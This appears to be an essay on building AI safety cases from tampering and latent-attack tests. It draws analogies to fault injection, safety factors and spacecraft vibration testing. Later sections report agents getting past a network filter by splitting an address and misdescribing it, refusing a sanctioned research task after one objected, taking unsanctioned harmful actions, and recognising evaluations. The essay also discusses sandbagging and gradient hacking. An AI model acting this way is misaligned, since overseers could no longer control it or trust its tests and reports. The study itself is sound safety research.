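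The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it is. Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024) explain in *Dependability in Embedded Systems* that a flip in a data register can corrupt the output, while one in a control register can freeze the system. A flip in a stored instruction may make the processor execute the wrong instruction, or it may have no effect because the processor had already marked that copy as invalid. Testers can also corrupt software directly. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a library of 2,870 faults for the Linux kernel in *Fault Injection based Failure Analysis of three CentOS-like Operating Systems*, including bad parameters, long delays and corrupted data buffers.

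The main measure is coverage, the share of errors that the protections handle. When Arlat and colleagues measure coverage against errors, they leave out faults that never cause an error, since those faults leave nothing for the protections to handle. They also warn that when an error seems to vanish without being detected, another mechanism may have removed it, or it may still be hidden in the system.

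### What the standards recommend

IEC 61508 is a general safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles. According to *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023), both recommend fault injection to prove that malfunctions will not violate safety requirements. ("Prove" is too strong for most campaigns, because testers inject only a sample of the possible faults.)

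The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest level. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), tables in the standard's software part mark each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral at each level. Hitex's *Fault Injection and Robustness Testing* (2018) reports that the standard recommends fault injection for testing individual pieces of software at levels A to C and highly recommends it at D. The standard also highly recommends fault injection in the development of integrated circuits, according to *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020).

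The recommendation for whole systems is the most relevant to language models. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, published before the standard itself, describes fault injection as highly recommended at levels C and D for safety measures that normal operation never triggers. Engineers inject faults there because no number of ordinary tests would trigger those measures.

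### What 3,000 faults without an escape show

Suppose that testers inject 3,000 randomly chosen faults and the protections handle every one. If the true escape rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of such faults escape. The calculation is the same as for randomly drawn prompts.

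The result depends on what "such faults" includes. If 2,700 of the 3,000 would have been harmless even without any protection, only 300 tested the protection, and up to 1% of the harmful ones could escape. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* avoids this problem by first identifying the faults that would cause a failure without the safety mechanism, then injecting only those.

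The mix of faults also matters. Suppose 2,900 of the faults hit data registers and 100 hit the control unit, but in real use half of all faults hit the control unit. Even with no escapes among those 100, the control unit's escape rate could be as high as about 3%, so the overall rate could be 1.5%, fifteen times the original bound. Arlat and colleagues therefore recommend drawing both the faults and the workload at random from what engineers expect in operation.

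To turn coverage into a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often faults occur. If a fleet of cars has 2,000 relevant faults a year, an escape rate of 0.1% means about two escapes a year. Research for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examined using fault injection to supply coverage figures for risk models of digital control systems.

Attacks on activations don't fit this calculation well. If a gradient attack fails from each of 3,000 randomly drawn prompts, it would probably succeed from fewer than 0.1% of prompts drawn the same way. This doesn't limit how many prompts cause harm by themselves. A tester could instead add 3,000 random perturbations to a harmless prompt's activations and see no harmful behavior. That would bound the harmful share of the perturbed region, but people who write jailbreaks don't pick states from it at random.

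### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Even in ordinary software, where engineers have large records of past bugs, injected faults often differ from real ones. Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues (2020), in *IBIR*, tested this with 157 real bugs in Java programs. They call an injected fault coupled to a real bug if every test that detects the fault also detects the bug. For each real bug, they injected 100 conventional faults, such as a reversed comparison. This produced a coupled fault in fewer than 1% of cases.

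The paper's own tool used the bug report to decide where to inject faults and drew on common patterns of real mistakes. It produced a coupled fault in 36% of cases, a large improvement, but it needed a report of the bug it was imitating and still failed in most cases. The conventional faults were also scattered over the whole program, so their poor result was partly due to being in the wrong place.

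Having a language model write the faults changes which failures appear. De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, injected faults into OpenStack, software that runs cloud data centres. They compared ProFIPy, a tool with hand-written rules, with two language models that they had fine-tuned on 5,007 real Python bugs. Across 122 test scenarios, all three methods had 37 target functions in common, 20 of them in Nova, the part that manages virtual machines:

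| Outcome on the shared functions | ProFIPy | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code ran (of 37) | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| Testers observed a failure (of 37) | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Nova service crashed at start-up (of 20) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Nova reported success but the result was unusable (of 20) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The two methods caused similar numbers of failures, but the failures differed in kind. The rule-based faults caused more silent failures, which a cloud operator could easily overlook, while the generated faults caused more crashes, which are easier to notice. The counts are small, and De Rosa and colleagues didn't compare these failures with ones caused by real bugs in OpenStack, so the experiment doesn't show which method is more realistic. They point out that a plausible change to the code isn't necessarily a realistic fault, even when the model that wrote it had learned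 from real bugs.

Whether the testers found silent failures also depended on how they looked for them. In one case, OpenStack reported that it had attached a storage volume when the volume was unusable, and the testers noticed only because they tried to write data to it and read it back. A test of a language model has the same weakness if it checks only whether the model refused and not what the reply contains.

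### Safety factors and proof loads

A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to carry twice the greatest load it will meet. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things a safety factor is meant to cover: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, errors in the theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. *Generalizing the safety factor approach* (Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson, 2006) distinguishes variability, which engineers can describe with probabilities, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The last three items on Hansson's list fall mostly under uncertainty.

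The precedent is attractive for AI because the list includes unknown ways of failing, and unknown jailbreaks are one example. But spare strength helps with only some unknown failures. If the bridge can hold twice its greatest load and undiscovered corrosion removes 30% of its strength, it can still carry 1.4 times that load. If wind twists the deck until it tears apart, being able to hold twice the weight of traffic may not help at all. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, so engineers may use one factor for permanent bending and another for fatigue.

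Proof loading applies the same idea to a finished object. An inspector might hang 12.5 tonnes from a crane rated for 10. If the crane holds, it can very probably lift 10 tonnes in the same position, even if the designer made mistakes. The test doesn't cover a sideways pull or twenty years of wear, and the extra weight might start a crack.

Toxicologists also use safety factors, and the underlying assumption is easier to see in their work. They take the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect on animals, then commonly divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. An animal dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram becomes 0.5 for people. Clausen and Cantwell (2007) point out in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that this makes sense only if a smaller dose is never more likely to cause the effect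 than a larger one. They call this the monotonicity assumption. The crane test also depends on it, because 10 tonnes must be easier to hold than 12.5.

Safety factors also don't replace probability estimates. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson conclude that the two approaches complement each other.

### When a harsher test misled engineers

Before a launch, engineers bolt each instrument to a machine called a shaker and vibrate it. They set the strength of the vibration by measuring vibration on the spacecraft and drawing a smooth line over the highest peaks. This looks conservative because the test is at least as strong as the measurements at every frequency.

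A spacecraft's panels are light and flexible, while a shaker is nearly rigid. At the frequency where an instrument would vibrate most on a fixed base, its motion pushes back on the panel and nearly stops the panel from moving. The measurements therefore dip at the frequency where the instrument is most vulnerable. The smooth line passes over this dip, so the shaker supplies full-strength vibration at that frequency.

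Scharton (1997), in *Force Limited Vibration Testing Monograph*, analyses a simple case. The instrument and the part of the spacecraft under it have the same mass, and each would vibrate at the frequency f₀ by itself. When joined, they resonate at 0.62f₀ and 1.62f₀. If the mounting point moves with acceleration a at some frequency f away from f₀, the force on an instrument of mass m is roughly

F = m × a / |1 − (f/f₀)²|

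If the highest acceleration in flight is a, the largest force is about 1.6 × m × a, at 0.62f₀. At f₀, only damping limits the force. If the damping is so light that the vibration is amplified 50 times, a shaker that keeps the acceleration at a exerts a force of 50 × m × a, about 31 times the largest force in flight. In this case, Scharton's remedy reduces the shaking at f₀ by a factor of 31.25.

Measurements on real hardware also showed large errors. In a noise test of the TOPEX satellite, the vibration near the feet of its electronic boxes dipped at some frequencies to 10 to 20 decibels below the level engineers had used in earlier shaker tests of the boxes. The shaker had therefore delivered 10 to 100 times too much vibration power at those frequencies.

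Some engineers had warned about this since the 1950s, but convenient force sensors weren't available until much later. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began limiting the shaker's force in 1990, after a component broke during a vibration test. Testers now put force sensors between the shaker and the instrument and reduce the vibration wherever the force reaches a limit based on flight conditions. In the 1996 test of the Cassini spacecraft, they monitored more than a hundred accelerations but used only the total force along the main axis to reduce the shaking. NASA's handbook *Force Limited Vibration Testing* (2012) describes the method's purpose as reducing overtesting caused by "unrealistically high base reaction forces".

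Scharton reports two cases in which engineers could compare a force-limited test with measurements on a larger assembly, and the test was still conservative in both. So the engineers kept a margin above real conditions, but now based it on the force the flight structure could exert.

Overtesting has a drawback even when nothing breaks. Scharton mentions components "built like a brick" to survive it, and the extra weight on a spacecraft limits what else it can carry. The LAT-trained models that resisted jailbreaks but could no longer follow most instructions may be similar, though nobody has shown that unrealistic perturbations caused the damage.

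### How far the analogy carries

Each part of these engineering tests has a rough counterpart in an attack on activations, but some of the knowledge behind it is missing:

| In engineering | In an attack on activations | What testers of language models lack |
|---|---|---|
| Injected fault | Latent perturbation | Records of which internal changes real prompts cause, and how often |
| Workload | Prompts under attack | A sample of the prompts that future attackers will write |
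| Readouts | Replies and a grader's scores | A precise definition of harm |
| Load | Size of the perturbation | A way to say how large a load a given prompt applies |
| Structure that holds the instrument | Earlier layers of the model | A description of the states those layers can produce |

The comparison is weakest on load. An engineer can weigh a truck and compare its weight with a bridge's limit, but measuring how far a jailbreak moves a model's activations isn't enough to tell how dangerous it is. A move of 3 in one direction may be dangerous while a move of 9 in another changes nothing important. A larger perturbation budget does include every attack that a smaller one allows, so with a perfect search, the worst harm could only stay the same or grow as the budget grew. But a larger individual change doesn't always have more effect. In Le and colleagues' work on password-locked models,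 editing every layer in a range unlocked far less hidden ability than editing five well-chosen ones, and the strongest of Lindsey's injected thoughts made Claude incoherent.

The vibration tests are a closer parallel than the bridge. A line over the highest peaks allows full-strength shaking at every frequency, including some where the real structure can't deliver it. Casper and colleagues' clipping similarly keeps each activation within its observed range but permits combinations that no prompt produces. Spacecraft engineers solved their problem by also measuring force. Liu and Chen's check for later neurons outside their normal range might help language models in a similar way, although it missed many failures in which only the combination of neurons was unusual.

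Testers of language models can borrow a practice from fault injection by checking that a perturbation did what they intended before they count good behaviour as a pass. Arlat and colleagues similarly leave out faults that never caused an error. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated robots in *EAST*. They inject faults such as delayed commands, swapped objects in an instruction, or a grip that opens too early, then confirm that each fault occurred. They obtained valid evidence for 63 of the 74 combinations of task, robot controller and fault type they set out to cover. In 82 valid runs the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule on the way, which a test of task success alone would have missed. Many of these faults could plausibly happen to a real robot, so the results are easier to interpret than those of an arbitrary change to a controller's activations.

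Engineers can also inject faults into the hardware that runs a neural network by flipping bits in its stored weights or activations. This tests for the effects of hardware errors, a different hazard from tampering attacks, though the two tests look much alike. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A network that keeps working despite such errors can tolerate a damaged chip. But when a jailbreak works, the chip is usually fine and the network computes exactly what its weights specify, so tolerance of bit flips is little evidence that a network resists jailbreaks.

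The engineering precedent is strongest when the protection under test sits outside the model. Suppose a separate monitor reads every reply and blocks harmful ones. If the model almost always refuses, ordinary tests rarely give the monitor anything to block, just as normal operation never invokes some of the safety measures in ISO 26262. A tester could steer the model into writing harmful replies and count how many the monitor catches. It would hardly matter that no prompt reproduces the steered activations, because the monitor reads only text. If the monitor blocked all of 3,000 such replies, the 0.1% bound would apply to replies drawn in the same way. The tester would still have to check that the steered replies resemble what a jailbroken model writes, since an attacker may ask for the answer in code or in another language.

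## What a safety case may claim from these tests

An assessor, who might work for a regulator or for a review board inside the company, needs claims that some result could prove wrong. An assessor can check the 0.1% bound on the monitor because it includes how many replies the testers tried and how they drew them. The claim "The model is robust to latent attacks" is much harder to check, because it could describe a test of one layer with a tiny budget or a month of varied attacks, and no single result would contradict it.

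A safety case has four parts. The claim is what the developer wants the assessor to believe, for example that users can't get the model to help with a certain crime. The evidence is test results and other records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is accurate, for example that the testers wrote only in English. The developer can answer that defeater with tests in other languages, limit the claim to English, or admit that the doubt remains.

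In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) take the claim to be that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. They worry that developers leave out dangers and that assessors don't notice the gaps, so they recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", as if the system were on trial.

### Which arguments tampering can support

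Clymer and colleagues explain their four types of argument with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is honest (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference).

In an inability argument, the claim is that the model couldn't cause the harm even with every restriction removed. Fine-tuning is already a standard step in such arguments. Testers choose safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, fine-tune the model on them, and show that it still fails. They don't have to check whether a prompt could have the same effect as fine-tuning, because the claim covers the unrestricted model.

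A control argument is the claim that safeguards such as filters and monitors stop a model from doing harm it could otherwise do. It holds only if outsiders can't get the weights and the safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of the second condition that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Testing the filters themselves, however harshly, would not have revealed it.

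Trustworthiness arguments claim that the model behaves well even though it could do harm. One obstacle is what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, inputs so rare that testers never encounter them but users eventually do. Christiano proposed relaxed adversaries to address much the same problem.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, but that inability probably won't remain the main argument in the long run.

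### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Assumption that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|
| No known prompt attack succeeds | A list of the attacks, with the time spent on each | Users will not find better attacks, and the model did not behave well only because it recognised the test |
| Tampering of stated kinds and budgets fails | Layers, budgets, training steps and number of settings tried | The search was thorough |
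| On comparable models, tampering succeeded at least as often as prompts | Both kinds of attack on many models, including some that resisted tampering | This model and future prompts resemble the ones in the comparison |
| No input can cause the failure | A proof over every permitted input | The formal definition of failure matches the real harm |

The first claim can be true even of a dangerous model. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes a hypothetical model that recognises test inputs and passes them to a separate component, which answers them harmlessly. A more ordinary defeater is that users together have far more time than testers, as in Christiano's illustration.

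The second claim is about a model that someone has altered, so a developer needs a further argument to draw conclusions about prompts from it. The third claim could supply that argument, but by itself it is about other models. The developer has to show both that this model resisted tampering and that prompts also failed on similar models that resisted tampering. Che and colleagues' comparison offers little support for the claim about similar models, since fine-tuning attacks succeeded on nearly all the models they tested.

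A track record of this kind would have to be very long to meet a threshold for catastrophes. To show that prompts break fewer than 0.1% of models that pass a tampering test, researchers would need about 3,000 independent models that passed the test, with none broken by prompts. This is the same calculation as for injected faults.

The developer can reach a low figure sooner by adding other protections. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a usable jailbreak exists, a 10% chance that a malicious user finds it before the developer does, and a 20% chance that the monitor then misses the conversation. The chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1%. But Clymer and colleagues point out that one jailbreak might work on the monitor as well as the model. In that case the chance that the monitor misses the conversation is close to 100%, and the total rises to about 0.5%.

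Only the fourth claim covers every prompt, and more testing can't extend the other claims that far. Clymer and colleagues say formal proof would be strong evidence in principle but is impractical. They know of no formal property that would be enough on its own to show that a model is trustworthy.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Hubinger's 2023 post *When can we trust model evaluations?* separates tests of capability from tests of alignment. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something if it tried, and alignment tests measure when it would try. Fine-tuning is useful mainly for capability tests.

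In the most reliable version, testers randomly split a set of questions, train the model on one part with correct answers, and score it on the other. A model that wanted to hide its knowledge would find this training hard to resist. The talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* explains that a model has a lot of control over which words it writes but not over how training changes it, since the training algorithm adjusts the weights by a calculation that doesn't pass through the model's reasoning. To interfere, the model would need to do gradient hacking, which means thinking in ways that influence how training alters it. Hubinger expects this to be difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

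Fine-tuning can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Clymer and colleagues mention too few examples, a training run that goes wrong, and demonstrations of one method when the model could succeed with another.

Reinforcement learning is easier to resist because it can reward only what the model tries. A model could hide an ability by never using it, which Hubinger calls exploration hacking. If the model succeeds once in a million attempts and training includes 10,000 attempts, the chance of getting even one success to reinforce is about 1%. Mixing in human demonstrations helps, but people may be unable to demonstrate the hardest tasks. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible, so anyone arguing from those results has to assume that the model was not exploration hacking.

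Fine-tuning is much weaker evidence about a model's disposition, because it changes the disposition. If testers train a model to cheat and it cheats, they have learned that it can cheat. Latent perturbations raise the same difficulty. Clymer and colleagues suggest finding the internal variable that represents a model's belief that it can safely misbehave, then increasing it. If the model then behaves badly, they say, it has probably been pretending to be aligned. That follows only if the same change would not alter an honest model's behaviour, but strong steering can impair a model's judgment in general.

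An assessor could accept a report of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved when Anthropic steered it to be less aware of being tested, but not the claim that the model is disposed to misbehave that often. If the model did not misbehave in such a test, that would not show that it has no hidden goals. Hubinger lists the key assumption behind such tests as "???" and thinks that judging alignment will require understanding a model's internals.

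One reply to *When can we trust model evaluations?* adds that fine-tuning a sufficiently powerful model to test its capabilities may be unsafe until someone has assessed the model's alignment. The test can produce a model that is better at the dangerous task than the one the developer plans to release. The developer may therefore need a separate safety case for running the test.

### A worked argument for a model without certain knowledge

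Suppose that a developer offers a chat model through a text interface, keeps the weights private and gives the model no web search. The developer filtered a dangerous branch of biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and wants to claim that the model can't help a non-expert with it. Before seeing any results, the developer and the assessor agree on these tests:

1. Experts write 2,000 questions that require short written answers, because multiple-choice options can give the answer away. They assign the underlying facts at random to a training half and a test half, so that no fact appears in both.
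2. Testers fine-tune the model on the training half with many different settings, for up to 10,000 steps. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps to undo most unlearning, but a model that survives only 16 steps may still contain the knowledge.
3. Testers use the training half to search for a single latent perturbation that works on every question. They repeat this at several layers with increasing budgets, until the model's general ability collapses.
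4. An outside team attacks the ordinary model with prompts, including long conversations, for 1,000 hours.
5. Testers repeat steps 2 and 3 on another model, which has the knowledge but has learned to hide it. If they can't recover the knowledge there, their failure on the first model means little.

The pass rule needs a number. Suppose the experts judge that a model scoring below 15% on the test half gives no useful help. The rule could then require the upper 95% confidence limit on the best attack's score to be below 15%. If the best attack scores 12% on the 1,000 test questions, the limit is

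0.12 + 1.645 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1000) ≈ 0.137

and the model passes. With only 100 questions, the same score would give a limit of 17.3% and the model would fail. Choosing the best of many attacks makes the score a little too high by luck, but that error is on the cautious side.

The model must also remain useful, or the developer could pass by releasing one that barely writes. Che and colleagues combine both aims in an unlearning score:

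(drop in dangerous knowledge − drop in general ability) / (original dangerous knowledge − score from guessing)

A score of 1 means the model has lost all the dangerous knowledge and no general ability. The best representation-rerouting model scored 0.96. TAR scored 0.09, although it was the only one that resisted tampering. The developer could compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data and require a score of at least 0.9.

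Suppose the model passes. Some defeaters remain:

- A user may paste in a scientific paper that contains the missing knowledge. Neither tampering test covers this, so the developer excludes it from the claim and makes a separate argument about it.
- The questions may be a poor guide to practical help. The experts could check this by having volunteers attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model's help.
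- Someone may steal the weights and teach the model what it lacks. That calls for an argument about the company's security.
- The developer may retrain the model or add web search, which would bring the missing documents back. The claim therefore has to end when the system changes.

The final wording might be:

> From January to June, this model is very unlikely to give a non-expert useful help with the listed topics from its own knowledge when used through the text interface without web search. Fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and latent attacks with the listed budgets did not raise its score above the agreed limit. This claim does not cover stolen copies of the model, later versions, or prompts that contain technical documents.

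A critic could overturn this claim with one fine-tuning run that reached 25% on the test questions. "Very unlikely" is still a judgment, because the confidence limit accounts only for the choice of questions and not for the chance that a different attack would have worked.

### If the latent attack succeeds and no prompt does

Now suppose the latent attack scores 45% on the test half, while fine-tuning reaches 12% and the prompt attacks 9%. The testers found the perturbation using other facts, so it can't have supplied these answers. The knowledge must be in the weights, and fine-tuning failed to bring it out. The inability claim is false whether or not any prompt could produce the same internal states.

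Mishra and colleagues' objection about unreachable states matters for the claim that replaces it, which is that users can't get at the knowledge:

> This model contains some of the listed knowledge, which a latent attack recovered. An outside team did not obtain it in 1,000 hours of attacks through the text interface, but the developer does not know whether another prompt could elicit it. The developer will monitor conversations on these topics, review this claim after three months, and withdraw the model if a prompt elicits the knowledge.

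An assessor might accept this wording for a topic where one leak would do limited harm. They should reject it for a weapon that could kill thousands, because it doesn't establish a low enough probability that a better prompt exists.

The result would mean less if the model were already known to have the knowledge and the latent attack had only stopped it from refusing, as steering did in Mishra and colleagues' tests. A claim that the model refuses would then depend almost entirely on the prompt attacks and the monitor.

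### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic published an argument of this kind on August 14, 2026. The argument is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The misalignment section is mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

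None of the eight main claims in Anthropic's section is that no input could cause a catastrophe. Fine-tuning can test claims like the first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third claim, which is about disposition, is that the models are very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it affects their behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment.

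Evidence from inside the models is most relevant to the last of these supports, since Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 included steering against test awareness and grader awareness. Such evidence also helped to interpret known misbehaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), describes a Mythos 5 agent that tried to fetch a web page although its instructions barred it from the internet. After it was blocked, the agent split the address into pieces to get past a filter, and in its written reasoning it called this a harmless connection test. Anthropic decoded the agent's activations and concluded that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. This is a fairly modest use of white-box evidence, because the action had already happened and only the agent's motive was in question.

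Anthropic judges that each of the four supports for the third claim makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". This combined rating is reasonable if the supports fail for different reasons. But a model's awareness that it is being tested could weaken several of them at once, since Anthropic's good experience with earlier models also came partly from tests.

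An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. If the first three supports leave a 10% chance of pervasive misalignment, and the alignment assessment would detect it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If a misaligned model recognised the tests half the time and then behaved well, the assessment would detect only 45% of such models, and a clean result would lower the chance to 5.8%.

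Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research warns that attempts to remove this awareness may only make it harder to detect. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in a set of cyber tests, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

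Anthropic makes another important concession about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It claims that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but not that such misalignment is unlikely to exist. It also admits that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and these are the failures that relaxed adversaries are supposed to find.

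An average over many tests can hide rare situations in which a model often fails. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic to ask which models, periods and types of evaluation were in the 141,006 runs that the company had reviewed after three security incidents. The total means little without that information. Three incidents in 141,006 runs would be about one in 47,000. Yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a single hacking exercise, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The two counts cover different behaviour and perhaps different models, so their ratio isn't meaningful. But a 21% rate in one situation is compatible with a very low overall rate if that situation is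 rare.

Outside assessors had limited means of checking the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their assessment for the evaluation organisation METR "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers working only from a report can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't rerun a steering experiment with a larger budget or a better control.

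### When the model is more capable than its assessors

Inability claims are the first to stop holding as models become more capable, because a model that can do most skilled work will have some dangerous abilities too. They also need new evidence for each model. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, for example, included an appendix on its models' limited ability to reason opaquely, but such a finding is weak evidence about a stronger successor.

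Claims that a model lacks particular facts may stay valid for longer. Clymer and colleagues note that even a clever attacker needs specific information for some attacks, such as details of the target's operating system. But a more capable model could work out some of the missing facts from related science that the developer left in its training data, so the tests would have to give it time to reason as well as check what it remembers. Removing facts also doesn't remove general skills such as persuasion.

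Every claim that depends on a failed attack assumes the attackers were good enough. Clymer and colleagues think human testers can keep up with moderately capable models, because the testers know the safeguards, can try repeatedly and can use AI help. They doubt this will hold for models whose work people can't reliably evaluate, since such a model might find a way around the safeguards that no tester considered. A failed attack also becomes weaker evidence as the model gets better at recognising and resisting tests.

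Even supervised fine-tuning might become less reliable. Hubinger makes two exceptions to the view that gradient hacking is hard: models that can edit their own weights, and models that have a database where they can record commitments about how they will respond to training. Notes can also spread a refusal from one agent to others. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic had several agents look for training data that would cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in their shared notepad that evading safety monitoring made it uncomfortable, and the others then stopped work too. None of them interfered with training, and many people would sympathise with the objection. Still, testers who fine-tune a model should probably keep it away from any notes left by earlier copies.

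Assessors could also ask other AI systems for help, as in Clymer and colleagues' deference arguments. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If an AI reviewer points out a missing test or an arithmetic error, people can check the point without trusting the reviewer. If it finds nothing wrong, its approval counts as evidence only if the assessor has separate grounds to think it is competent and honest, and a judgment about honesty is again a claim about disposition.
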